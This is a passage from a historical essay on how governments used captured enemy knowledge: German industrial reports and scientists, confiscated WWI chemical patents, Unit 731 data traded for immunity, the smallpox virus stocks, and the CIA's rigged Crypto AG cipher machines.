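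O'Reagan does not claim that the programme was worthless. German chemistry and aerospace were ahead in important areas, and some companies gained indirectly. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product by a process unrelated to the German one, but said that the German example had given it the confidence to try. Such benefits are hard to price, and O'Reagan offers no total to replace Gimbel's $10 billion. His argument is still enough to reject that figure as a measure of what the Americans gained, because at best it measures what the Germans had spent.

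### What the reports could not convey

British manufacturers soon complained that even good reports did not enable them to copy a German process. To make its reports useful to whole industries, BIOS had put competing firms on the same team, so that each would stop the others from leaving out the interesting parts. The head of the American publication office envied the results. Yet an official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power wrote in July 1946 that few reports, if any, would be enough to introduce a German process in Britain. The textile and chemical company Courtauld's had already sent a team to an I.G. Farben plant at Dormagen, but wanted to go back because the information it needed to build a factory "can only be obtained from the Dormagen technicians". The chemical manufacturers' association argued that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words".

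Manufacturers' complaints that the reports were useless are strong evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, but the manufacturers had something to gain. They were also asking for private visits to German factories, which would help only the visiting firm, while a published report helped every competitor. Still, British officials came to the same conclusion, even though they had thought it wrong to use an army of occupation to benefit particular companies. In 1946 they gave way and allowed longer visits by individual firms.

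The change made the programme less fair and harder to share with allies. Veterans of the British T-Force remembered a textile manufacturer named Muschamp who told them to ship machine tools to his company. The officer in charge refused because he could send goods only to government bodies. Two days later, the officer received instructions from London to address the tools to the Ministry of Supply, care of Muschamp's firm.

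France had doubted from the start that separating experts from their surroundings made sense, and French officials feared it would leave scientists "practically sterile". Under the French alternative, which Cassidy describes as "exploitation in place", French students trained in German institutes and German experts visited French companies. O'Reagan's later summary of his research quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as saying in 1948 that the best way to send information was to "wrap it up in a person".

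### Patents confiscated in the First World War

An earlier seizure provides better quantitative evidence. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents that could help the war effort, and a week before the armistice in 1918 Congress extended it to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation granted 326 American firms non-exclusive licences to 727 of them.

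In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) asked whether this access led Americans to invent more or to rely on German ideas. They collected 128,953 American patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals. The patent office divides these classes into 7,248 subclasses, of which 336 contained at least one licensed German patent. The other 6,912 serve as the comparison group. Tariffs, better scientific education and the general growth of the industry affected both groups, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the licences from these other influences.

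Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. To take invented numbers, suppose that patents by Americans rose from 0.20 to 0.80 a year in the average licensed subclass, and from 0.40 to 0.85 in the average unlicensed one. The increases are 0.60 and 0.45, so the estimated effect of licensing is 0.15. The actual regression is, in slightly simplified form:

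patents by Americans = *β* × (licensed subclass × after 1918) + *γ* × (patents by foreigners) + subclass effect + year effect + error

The subclass effect accounts for permanent differences between kinds of chemicals, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed for all of them at once. The number of foreign patents is a proxy for technical progress within a subclass. With these controls, *β* is the number of extra patents per year associated with licensing, which Moser and Voena estimate at 0.151. The average subclass had 0.619 patents a year by Americans after the war, so this is an increase of about 24%. The paper's abstract gives a rounder 20%.

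The obvious worry is that firms chose which patents to license, and may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Several checks count against this:

- Before the war, American patenting in the two groups showed no systematic difference in trend.
- French inventors, who could not get the licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses.
- When the economists used the number of German patents available for licensing, instead of relying on the firms' choices, the estimated effect was somewhat larger.

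German competition does not seem to explain the result either. German inventors received only 32 American patents in these classes in 1919, down from 259 in 1911, but they had 353 in 1930, when the American gains were still growing.

The gains took a long time to appear. The difference between the groups did not become statistically significant until 1927. The full effect began around 1931, and from 1932 the increase was above 40%. Since the patent office took about three years to grant a patent, inventors must have filed the applications behind the full effect in about 1928, six to nine years after firms had obtained most of the licences.

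The companies' own experience suggests why it took so long. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The German company BASF had patented its process for making ammonia with careful details of temperature and pressure, but had left out how to prepare the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. The Winthrop Chemical Company had the German company Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents, and still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. (AI model weights might be easier to use without their makers.)

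Firms seem to have overcome this by practising. At Du Pont, the company's own licences had about four times the effect of licences held by other firms, as one would expect if people learned mainly by making the product themselves.

The delay also affects how to judge the documents of 1945. Most of the disappointed remarks that O'Reagan collected come from the first two years, when even a successful transfer might have produced few visible results, so they deserve somewhat less weight. But in 1953 a speaker in Parliament still said it was "generally agreed" that the investigations had been disappointing. A company that took out a licence probably also meant to make the product, whereas anyone could buy a report and never use it.

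Confiscation did not obviously discourage the original inventors. In a follow-up study, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany.

### Slave labour and the Soviet threat

Some of the people the United States hired had helped run Mittelwerk, an underground factory where slave labourers built V-2s in notoriously brutal conditions. According to DJangi, Georg Rickhey was in charge of acquiring enslaved workers there, and his subordinate Arthur Rudolph managed rocket production. The Americans sent Rickhey back to Germany in 1947 to face war crimes charges, and the court acquitted him. Rudolph stayed and helped develop the Saturn V. In the early 1980s the Justice Department prepared a war crimes case against him, and in 1984 he gave up his citizenship and left the country to avoid a trial.

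In January 1947 the Washington Post reported that the public disapproved, by 10 to 7, of importing Nazi scientists. Crim points out that the United States gave jobs and citizenship to hundreds of devout Nazis while keeping Holocaust survivors out.

In mid-1945 the programme's stated purposes were to shorten the war against Japan and to help American military research, and the early fear was that German scientists might continue their work in neutral countries. The main defence of the programme, that the Soviets would otherwise get the men, became more important as relations worsened. The removals of October 1946 showed that this danger was real, though it was smaller for the rocket team than for specialists in the Soviet zone. Von Braun's group had deliberately surrendered to the Americans, and one of its engineers later said that they were "mortally afraid of the Soviets".

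The argument for denying specialists to the Soviet Union also justifies much less than the United States did. The Americans had to keep these men out of Soviet reach, but they did not have to give them careers or hide their pasts. They kept hundreds of families in villages without employing them, which was harsh treatment of people charged with no crime, but it shows that denial did not require recruitment. For suspected war criminals, a trial and a prison sentence would have been a better way to keep them from the Soviets. Overlooking their records made sense only if the government wanted their work, as it did when it gave Japanese biological weapons researchers immunity in return for their data.

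## Biological weapons data kept for military and defensive research

Unit 731 was the best known of several Japanese army units that developed biological weapons in occupied China. Its staff, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii, infected prisoners with deadly diseases and dissected some of them alive. Historians believe about 3,000 people died in the experiments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. paid Unit 731 members for data* (2005).

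The Japanese doctors' papers recorded what diseases did to prisoners, so they were both military data and evidence for murder trials. The German rocket engineers' designs were not in themselves evidence of a crime, although the engineers had worked in a programme that used slave labour. American officials had to choose between using the Japanese data for research and using it in court, and they kept it for research and protected the doctors from prosecution.

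### How Ishii's staff gained immunity

Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of American biological weapons research, sent a series of investigators to Japan. The first, Murray Sanders, arrived in 1945. He later admitted personally asking General MacArthur to guarantee an amnesty for Ishii and his staff in return for their research, according to *Biological Warfare in Korea*, an article on the much-disputed charge that the United States used germ weapons in the Korean War. Arvo Thompson followed and questioned Ishii early in 1946. At this stage the Japanese officers denied experimenting on people.

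Soviet evidence soon made the denials hard to believe. Soviet troops had captured members of the unit, and *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) reports that the Soviet prosecutor in Tokyo gave his American counterpart the main evidence in 1946. Early in 1947, Soviet officials asked to question Ishii. The Americans now knew that he had more to tell them and that a rival wanted the same information.

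Ishii used this interest to bargain, offering to reveal much more if the Americans gave him and his associates written immunity, according to China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, which draws on a published collection of documents. In May 1947 MacArthur's headquarters forwarded the offer to Washington and suggested that most of the Japanese would talk if merely told that their information would stay in intelligence channels and not be used as evidence. An interdepartmental committee then concluded that the data's importance to national security would "far outweigh the value accruing from 'war crimes' prosecution". The State Department still resisted a written promise because it expected serious embarrassment if one became public. Ishii never received written immunity, but the United States did not prosecute him, and he died at home in 1959.

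The Americans also paid. In 2005 the historian Keiichi Tsuneishi found two memoranda from July 1947 in the US National Archives. In them, Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, the head of MacArthur's intelligence section (G-2), reported spending between 150,000 and 200,000 yen on direct payments, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills. The Japan Times used civil servants' starting salaries to estimate that 200,000 yen in 1947 was worth 20 to 40 million yen in 2005, or roughly $180,000 to $360,000.

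In *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*, Tsuneishi (2006) calls the payments astonishing because a victor can usually command cooperation. But Ishii's men had demolished their headquarters before the Soviets arrived and hidden some of the evidence. Willoughby wrote that they had also sworn an oath not to incriminate one another. A threat of prosecution would have given them a reason to say less, because any useful answer would also have incriminated them.

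Norbert Fell, who came from Fort Detrick in 1947, had the doctors prepare three reports, on anthrax, glanders (a disease that mainly affects horses) and plague. The Library of Congress now holds them. American documents also mention a report on human experiments by 19 doctors, which Tsuneishi had not been able to find. Reed says Fort Detrick still has records of thousands of tissue slides. Willoughby's list of the most valuable items included field trials on Chinese people and a full report on biological warfare against humans, which he described as "the only information available in world".

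The bargain depended on secrecy, so American officials kept the evidence from the international tribunal trying Japanese leaders in Tokyo. B. V. A. Röling, the Dutch judge on that tribunal, learned about it only in 1981, after the American journalist John Powell published details of the experiments. Röling called it "a bitter experience" to discover that the US government had hidden such crimes from the court. Many of the records were still undisclosed decades later, according to a statement to the US Senate (Congressional Record, 1999).

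### What the data were worth

Willoughby called the payments "a mere pittance" for "the fruit of 20 years' laboratory tests and research". In December 1947 Edwin Hill, a senior scientist at Fort Detrick, reported that American laboratories could not have obtained such information because of "scruples attached to human experimentation".

Fell, who had supervised the reports, was less impressed. He called the human results "somewhat fragmentary" because none of the experiments had used enough people for statistically valid conclusions. In a hypothetical experiment where three of five infected people died, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%.

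Tsuneishi argues that G-2 exaggerated the data's value to protect its budget. Washington was about to restrict the secret funds, and Willoughby needed a success to show for them. Tsuneishi also suspects G-2 of spreading the idea that all three reports described human experiments. In his reading, the plague report records an investigation of an outbreak in Manchuria in 1940, and it identifies the dead by initials, age and sex. The other two reports do describe human experiments. They give no initials, seldom mention an age and sometimes leave out even the sex. (Tsuneishi does not doubt that the unit experimented with plague as well.)

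Willoughby's motive is a good reason to distrust his praise, but it does not show that the data were useless. Hill did not depend on G-2's funds, although he too was reporting on the success of his own mission. Even a small sample can help researchers who have no human data. Fell's judgement still deserves the most weight, because he knew the subject and had no obvious reason to belittle results he collected himself.

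The Americans could not have known what the data was worth before they struck the bargain. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers cannot know the value of information until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Ishii's staff released their results gradually, which made it harder for the Americans to take the data and then back out. The Americans had no similar protection against disappointing results. They had signed nothing, so in principle they could still have prosecuted the doctors, but a trial would have exposed the deal.

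A group of 180 Chinese victims and relatives sued for compensation in Japan. In 2002, the court accepted that the unit had spread plague among them, but it rejected their claim on legal grounds.

### The Soviet trial at Khabarovsk

In December 1949 a Soviet military court in Khabarovsk tried twelve captured members of the Japanese army for their part in the biological weapons programme. It convicted all of them and sentenced them to terms of 2 to 25 years. The Soviet Union had temporarily abolished the death penalty, so 25 years was the maximum. The survivors were back in Japan by 1956.

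After the verdict, the Soviet newspaper Izvestia demanded that the Americans arrest Ishii. MacArthur dismissed the trial as "false communist propaganda", according to Reed. The central charge was true, and MacArthur's staff had the evidence for it, though the Soviet government did want to embarrass the United States. Western newspapers largely ignored the trial.

The Soviet Union seems to have used captured Japanese material too. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the army built a research complex at Sverdlovsk in 1946, closely following captured Japanese plans. Alibek was born in 1950, so he was relying on what he had heard or read. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and little documentary evidence has emerged to show how much the Japanese plans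 mattered. If Alibek is right, the Soviets still obtained useful Japanese material, even though American secrecy kept the doctors' reports from them.

### The protective-purposes exception

Both countries later agreed to give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government may therefore keep a deadly pathogen to test a vaccine or a detector. Article II also allowed governments to divert old stocks to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them.

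The exception meets the same defensive need as the Western tests on captured tabun, but it makes the legality of a collection depend on the owner's purpose, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose that they put the chance that a country has a weapons programme at 10%, and inspectors then find a small collection of lethal pathogens there. Suppose also that 95% of countries with weapons programmes have such a collection, as do 90% of countries without one, because they do defensive research. (All these numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that this country has a weapons programme is now

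(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

The discovery has raised the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. Industrial-scale production would be much stronger evidence of a weapons programme. If inspectors would find it in 60% of countries with weapons programmes and 2% of the others, finding it would raise the estimate from 10% to about 77%.

The convention has no inspectors, however, and sets no numerical limits on quantities. A draft protocol would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The Soviet Union had already cheated. It helped to draft the convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme into the largest the world has known. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued in violation of the treaty.

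### American copies of Soviet weapons

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a genetically altered pathogen that Russian scientists had created, to check whether the American vaccine still protected against it. The government described all three as defensive, and the first two did not use real weapons agents.

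The vaccine project fits the exception fairly well, because it needed only a small quantity of the pathogen and the United States had already tried to get a sample from Russia. The bomb is harder to defend. The exception applies to agents and toxins, while a separate clause of the convention bans weapons and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". That clause has no exception for protective research, and some Clinton administration officials worried that the copies violated it. A defender could answer that a device built to measure a threat is not designed for hostile purposes. The text allows either reading, but the defender's reading would let a government build almost any weapon as long as it said the purpose was only to study it.

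If Iraq or Iran had run the same three projects, American officials would probably have seen them as signs of a weapons programme. The United States could have reduced suspicion by declaring the work in the yearly exchange of information about biodefence programmes that members of the convention had agreed to in 1991. Instead, other governments learned of the projects from a newspaper, six weeks after the United States had rejected inspections.

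### The records of Project Coast

In 1981, South Africa's apartheid government began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme led by the military doctor Wouter Basson. The programme was officially defensive, but in 1998 scientists who had worked for it told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about poisons meant for assassinating the government's opponents.

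The South African government ended the programme in the early 1990s but kept its technical records. Staff copied them onto optical discs, which the government locked away, and were supposed to destroy the paper originals. Keeping the discs did not obviously break the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological agents and weapons but does not mention information. American and British diplomats worried that the programme's knowledge would spread, and they raised this with the government in 1994, shortly before Nelson Mandela became president.

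In January 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks full of Project Coast documents at the home of one of his associates. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002, including those related to the programme. Around the same time, Daan Goosen, the first head of Project Coast's biological laboratory, offered to sell the US government a collection of bacteria that he and former colleagues had kept. The Washington Post reported in 2003 that the deal had fallen through.

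Project Coast is the clearest of these cases in one respect, because witnesses later described offensive work that the government had called defensive. An inspector could not have learned this from the discs alone, since a government might keep the same files to plan attacks, treat victims or prosecute the people responsible. The trunks also raised doubts about how many other copies existed, which nobody outside the programme knew, even if the discs themselves were secure.

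### Two official smallpox collections

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the disease no longer existed outside laboratories. Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, was still in freezers around the world. In 1978 it had escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer.

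WHO had already begun to reduce the number of collections. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975 and only two by 1984. These were the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Russian collection later moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

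Having fewer collections reduced the risk of accidents, but it could not stop a custodian that wanted a weapon. The Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign and supplied much of its vaccine. According to Alibek, it also kept a secret stockpile of smallpox for use in war, and Vector was one of the institutes in its weapons programme. Outsiders have not been able to confirm the stockpile's size. Eradication had made such a weapon more attractive, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

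WHO sends a team to inspect both repositories every two years. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the inspectors use a standard for managing biological risks in laboratories, and that successive visits had found the virus securely stored. At the most recent inspection in Atlanta, in April and May 2026, WHO found no problems that needed immediate correction. The inspections only check whether known laboratories are looking after known samples properly, so they cannot show that a government has no other samples elsewhere.

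A government may not know about all the dangerous material it holds. In June 2014, staff at an American facility outside the CDC found 16 old vials that they suspected contained smallpox. Tests found live virus in six of them. For three decades, the United States had officially kept the virus only in Atlanta, and nobody seems to have hidden the vials on purpose. The CDC later destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

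### The debate over destroying the virus

WHO came close to ending the debate in the 1990s. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reported that in September 1994 WHO's ten-member expert committee unanimously judged that the danger of biological warfare or an accident outweighed the benefits of research with the virus. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* reports that in 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the recommendation to destroy the virus and scheduled the destruction for 1999. Until then, the two laboratories could use the virus to develop diagnostic tests, drugs and a safer vaccine.

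The deadline of 30 June 1999 passed without the smallpox virus stocks being destroyed. The World Health Assembly had authorised "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest and later extended it, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003). In 2011 the Assembly held what Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, called a "stormy discussion", in which the United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus and other countries wanted to destroy it. The Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but did not set a new date.

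Its position has since moved towards keeping them. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the committee now advises, by consensus, that they be kept, both to prepare for smallpox and to help with mpox, a related disease. In 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping them for these purposes. It plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

Supporters of retention mainly argue that the research still produces useful medicines and tests. In 2018 most of the committee's members thought that, apart from studies already approved, vaccine research no longer needed live virus. They were divided over diagnostic tests, but most thought that drug development still needed live virus. American regulators had just approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently, in case the virus became resistant to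 the first.

In 2021, American regulators approved a second drug, brincidofovir, which does work differently. The committee still recommended further drug development in November 2024, according to WHO's *Progress reports*. It had some new reasons, as doctors had seen rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat in mpox patients who needed long treatment, and countries had reported almost 125,000 confirmed mpox cases since 2022. But mpox is much less deadly than smallpox, and its virus is available for direct study. The outbreak therefore strongly supports research on this family of viruses, but gives less reason to keep variola in particular.

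Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, makes a broader scientific case for keeping the virus. It can alter the human immune response in ways that researchers are only beginning to understand, and some research into these effects might need the intact virus. This argument could justify keeping the virus for as long as researchers remain interested in it, whereas a research programme with defined goals can end.

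Some of the experts who advise on the question work for institutions with an interest in it. In *Researchers*, Grant describes how three scientists led by Inger Damon of the CDC appealed against destroying the two collections, one of which the CDC holds. David Ulaeto, the chair of WHO's committee, works at a British defence laboratory, according to WHO. These ties are a reason for governments to seek other opinions as well, although they do not make the experts' advice wrong, and few people outside such institutions have the relevant experience.

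Those who favour destruction point out that as long as laboratories keep the virus, it could escape or reach people who would misuse it. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a 2011 article, argues that the approved research was largely complete and that hostile states might use the American and Russian collections to justify their own weapons. It concludes that both countries had "lost the moral high ground". The worry about appearances has some basis, since American plans to modify the virus genetically alarmed many governments in 2005, according to a briefing reproduced in PHM's *Smallpox eradication*. WHO now prohibits such work.

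According to the same 2011 article, any new case of smallpox would have to be deliberate if the official stocks were gone. The vials discovered three years later weaken that argument, since a forgotten sample could also cause an outbreak.

Synthetic DNA has complicated the choice between keeping and destroying the smallpox samples. In 2016, WHO's committee learned that scientists had used it to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox. If a skilled laboratory could do the same with smallpox, destroying the samples would no longer make the virus extinct. Weinstein treats this as a reason to keep the virus, so that researchers can prepare for its return. But the samples would also be less necessary, because scientists could recreate the virus if they needed it.

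Russian and American scientists had sequenced complete genomes of the smallpox virus by 1994, and WHO had put off destroying the virus partly so that they could finish. The information needed to identify the virus, and perhaps one day to rebuild it, was already in print by the time WHO's experts recommended destruction. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, blames the delay in destroying the virus for the risk that someone could synthesise it. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, written for the 2024 Assembly, mistakenly says that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996, so destroying it then would have prevented anyone from synthesising it.

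The remaining obstacle is distrust between the United States and Russia. In 2014 The Independent noted that tensions over Ukraine were likely to make each more suspicious that the other would secretly keep some of the virus. A vial is small enough to hide in any freezer, so inspectors would have little chance of finding it. As in the earlier game of two captors, an agreement to destroy the virus would therefore hold only if the penalty for cheating were very large.

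Still, destroying the official stocks would change what outsiders could conclude from finding the virus. Russia and the United States now have a lawful reason to hold it. If they gave it up, no defensive laboratory would have a legitimate collection of it. Suppose a country with a weapons programme still had a 95% chance of having the virus, but the chance for a country without one fell from 90% to 1%, to allow for forgotten vials. Finding the virus would then raise the estimated chance of a weapons programme from 10% to about 91%.

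## Captured communication systems that stayed in operation

A captured communication system is most useful while its users don't know about the capture, because they stop talking freely once they know who is listening. Smallpox virus, by contrast, is just as useful to a laboratory when everyone knows the laboratory has it. A captor that keeps the capture secret can read new messages for as long as the users trust the system, but announcing the capture or destroying the equipment leaves it with only the messages already sent. However, secrecy also hides the operation from people who might object to it.

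### German receivers and Soviet messages

In the spring of 1945, Britain and the United States sent teams of codebreakers into Germany to find cipher equipment, documents and the specialists who used them. They called the operation TICOM, after the Target Intelligence Committee. *The Russian Fish with Caviar* (Rezabek, 2014) describes what was probably its most important find.

On 21 May, three TICOM officers visited a prisoner-of-war camp in Bavaria to follow up a tip. A German prisoner told them that his unit had intercepted Soviet radio teleprinters, which sent typed text over the air. The Soviet system split messages across up to nine channels at once, so an eavesdropper needed a special receiver to reassemble them. The next day the prisoners dug up their receivers, which weighed about 7.5 tons in total, from under the cobblestones of a barracks at Rosenheim. The prisoners assembled one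 set on the spot and began picking up Soviet traffic while the officers watched.

The Allies flew the equipment to England and brought six of the prisoners to operate it in a village near Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The engineers wanted to study the machines, while the analysts wanted as many messages as possible. The officer in charge mostly sided with the analysts, because he thought his staff would learn more by watching the Germans work than by interrogating them. Within a week, British staff were running one of the sets without German help. By then the post office was asking about interference with local BBC reception, so the British moved the work to an intercept station in Kent.

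At about this time, British manufacturers who read reports on German factories were finding that they could do little without the technicians. TICOM avoided this problem by taking the operators along with the machines.

The first results were modest. Messages from Baku were unencrypted, but they dealt with factories, imports and shortages. Military messages were harder to read, and the most secret ones used a system that the Germans had not tried to break. By August 1946 the British, the US Army and the US Navy had all shelved the work on enciphered traffic, mainly because demobilisation had left them short of staff.

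The Americans kept collecting the unencrypted messages, probably using what they had learned from the captured receivers. In August 1948 the Soviet Union changed its codes and ciphers, and the West lost the other traffic it had been reading. According to Rezabek, the dull economic messages were Western eavesdroppers' only insight into the Soviet Union for many years afterwards. If the Allies had shown off the receivers in 1945, Soviet officials would have had a good reason to encrypt those messages too.

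### Did Britain hand out captured Enigma machines?

Britain broke Enigma, the main German cipher machine, during the Second World War and kept its success secret. According to a well-known story, it sold or gave captured machines to former colonies and other governments after the war so that it could read their messages. The website Cipher Machines and Cryptology presents as fact a version in which the Allies confiscated the surviving machines and sold most of them to other countries.

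The evidence that Britain supplied Enigma machines to third world countries in order to spy on them is poor. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that the Enigma expert Mark Baldwin found several books that repeat the claim but no proof of it. Nobody seems to know which countries received machines, which models they got or how long they used them. Enigmas now sell for very high prices, yet almost none have come onto the market from Africa, the Middle East or South America. When Baldwin asked about the claim at a meeting attended by many Enigma specialists, they had only two leads: 30 machines that ended up in Israel, and one from Argentina in an American collection. Neither lead shows that Britain supplied the machines to spy on their users.

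Until 1959, British intelligence kept 20 Enigmas and 50 bombes, the machines that helped find Enigma settings, according to War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed*. Historians used to believe that Britain destroyed its bombes when the war ended. Britain could therefore have read Enigma traffic after the war, which weakens one objection to the story that it planted Enigmas. But keeping the bombes "against a rainy day" does not show that it did so.

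At least two organisations used Enigmas after 1945. Cryptii's *Norway Enigma "Norenigma"* mentions captured machines that Norway's police security service modified and used, but does not say who supplied them. *The Last Days of the Enigma*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, covers the better documented case. The East German police used Enigmas in Berlin until 1955 while the United States read their messages. Most of the messages were about fires and minor arrests, but the codebreakers gave them high priority, probably because the CIA was tapping East German cables from a tunnel under Berlin and wanted to know whether the police had noticed.

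### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

The practice alleged in the Enigma story did happen, on a much larger scale, with the Swiss company Crypto AG. The main account is Miller (2020), *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation based on a secret CIA history and a parallel German one. The article also appeared in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Both histories come from people who were proud of the operation, so their claims of success deserve some caution. The CIA and the German intelligence service, the BND, declined to comment, but officials in both countries did not dispute the documents' authenticity.

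Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, had made his fortune selling a portable cipher machine to the US Army during the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a better one that briefly defeated American codebreakers, who feared that governments around the world would buy it. Over dinner at a Washington club in 1951, Hagelin and his old friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, reached what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding". Its purpose at this stage was to limit which countries could get strong cipher machines. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker models to the others. In return he would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales.

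Electronic cipher machines let the NSA go from denying other governments secure equipment to spying on them. In the mid-1960s Hagelin needed help to move from gears to circuits, and the NSA provided it. An electronic cipher machine of this kind mixes each message with a long stream of characters that should look random. An NSA analyst realised that the stream could be designed to appear endless while repeating after a fairly short interval, which would give codebreakers with powerful computers a pattern to work on. In 1967 Crypto began selling an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the flaws could sometimes cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds.

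By then Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about who would own the company after him. French intelligence and its West German counterpart, the BND, were interested too. The CIA agreed to a joint purchase with the Germans on condition that they shut the French out. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto for about $5.75 million, each taking half. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

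Crypto's customers paid for much of the operation. Annual sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two agencies split the profits. The Post puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, but *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring of the University of Warwick, puts it at over sixty. The two counts may cover different periods or products. The two most important targets, the Soviet Union and China, suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

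### What the rigged machines revealed

According to the CIA history, Crypto at times accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, including in the 1980s. During the Camp David peace talks in 1978, the NSA read the messages the Egyptian president sent home. When Iran held American diplomats hostage a year later, President Carter regularly asked the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, how Tehran was reacting to American proposals. Inman said he could answer about 85% of the time. During Iran's war with Iraq, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages from Crypto machines and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications. The United States also passed intelligence on Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War.

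These figures show how much the agencies read, but not how often what they read changed what they did. The histories contain little information about that, though it would be the best measure of the operation's worth.

The owners' hardest task was deceiving their own staff. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syrian messages had suddenly become unreadable. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, had apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines on his visits to Damascus, and the chief executive fired him. The following year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. The factory had built 50 machines using the algorithm before managers noticed. They sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

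In 1979 the agencies recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation made it difficult for the engineers to challenge his designs. The new flaws had to go undetected by the usual statistical tests and look like human error if anyone found them. Widman also reassured customers. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages, he flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina continued to buy Crypto equipment.

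Using the intelligence in public also risked exposing the operation. After a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin disco in 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and began to worry about its own. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that the company paid for his release. Bühler came home suspicious and talked to journalists. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

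### Germany's exit and the Swiss inquiry

The German partners had long been uneasy about the Americans' willingness to spy on allies, including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. After the Cold War they needed the intelligence less and risked more damage in Europe if the operation was exposed. The Bühler affair made exposure seem likely. In September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto Museum dates sole American ownership from 30 June 1994, so the transfer seems to have taken some months. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, although the company had stopped making money by the mid-1990s and needed American subsidies to survive.

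In February 2020, after journalists revealed the operation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) opened an inquiry. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service set out to break the same machines itself, and later obtained the technical details with American consent. The inquiry considered this legal, because Swiss law allowed the service to work with a foreign partner to gather information about other countries. But it held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto did, and said it was wrong that successive defence ministers had known nothing.

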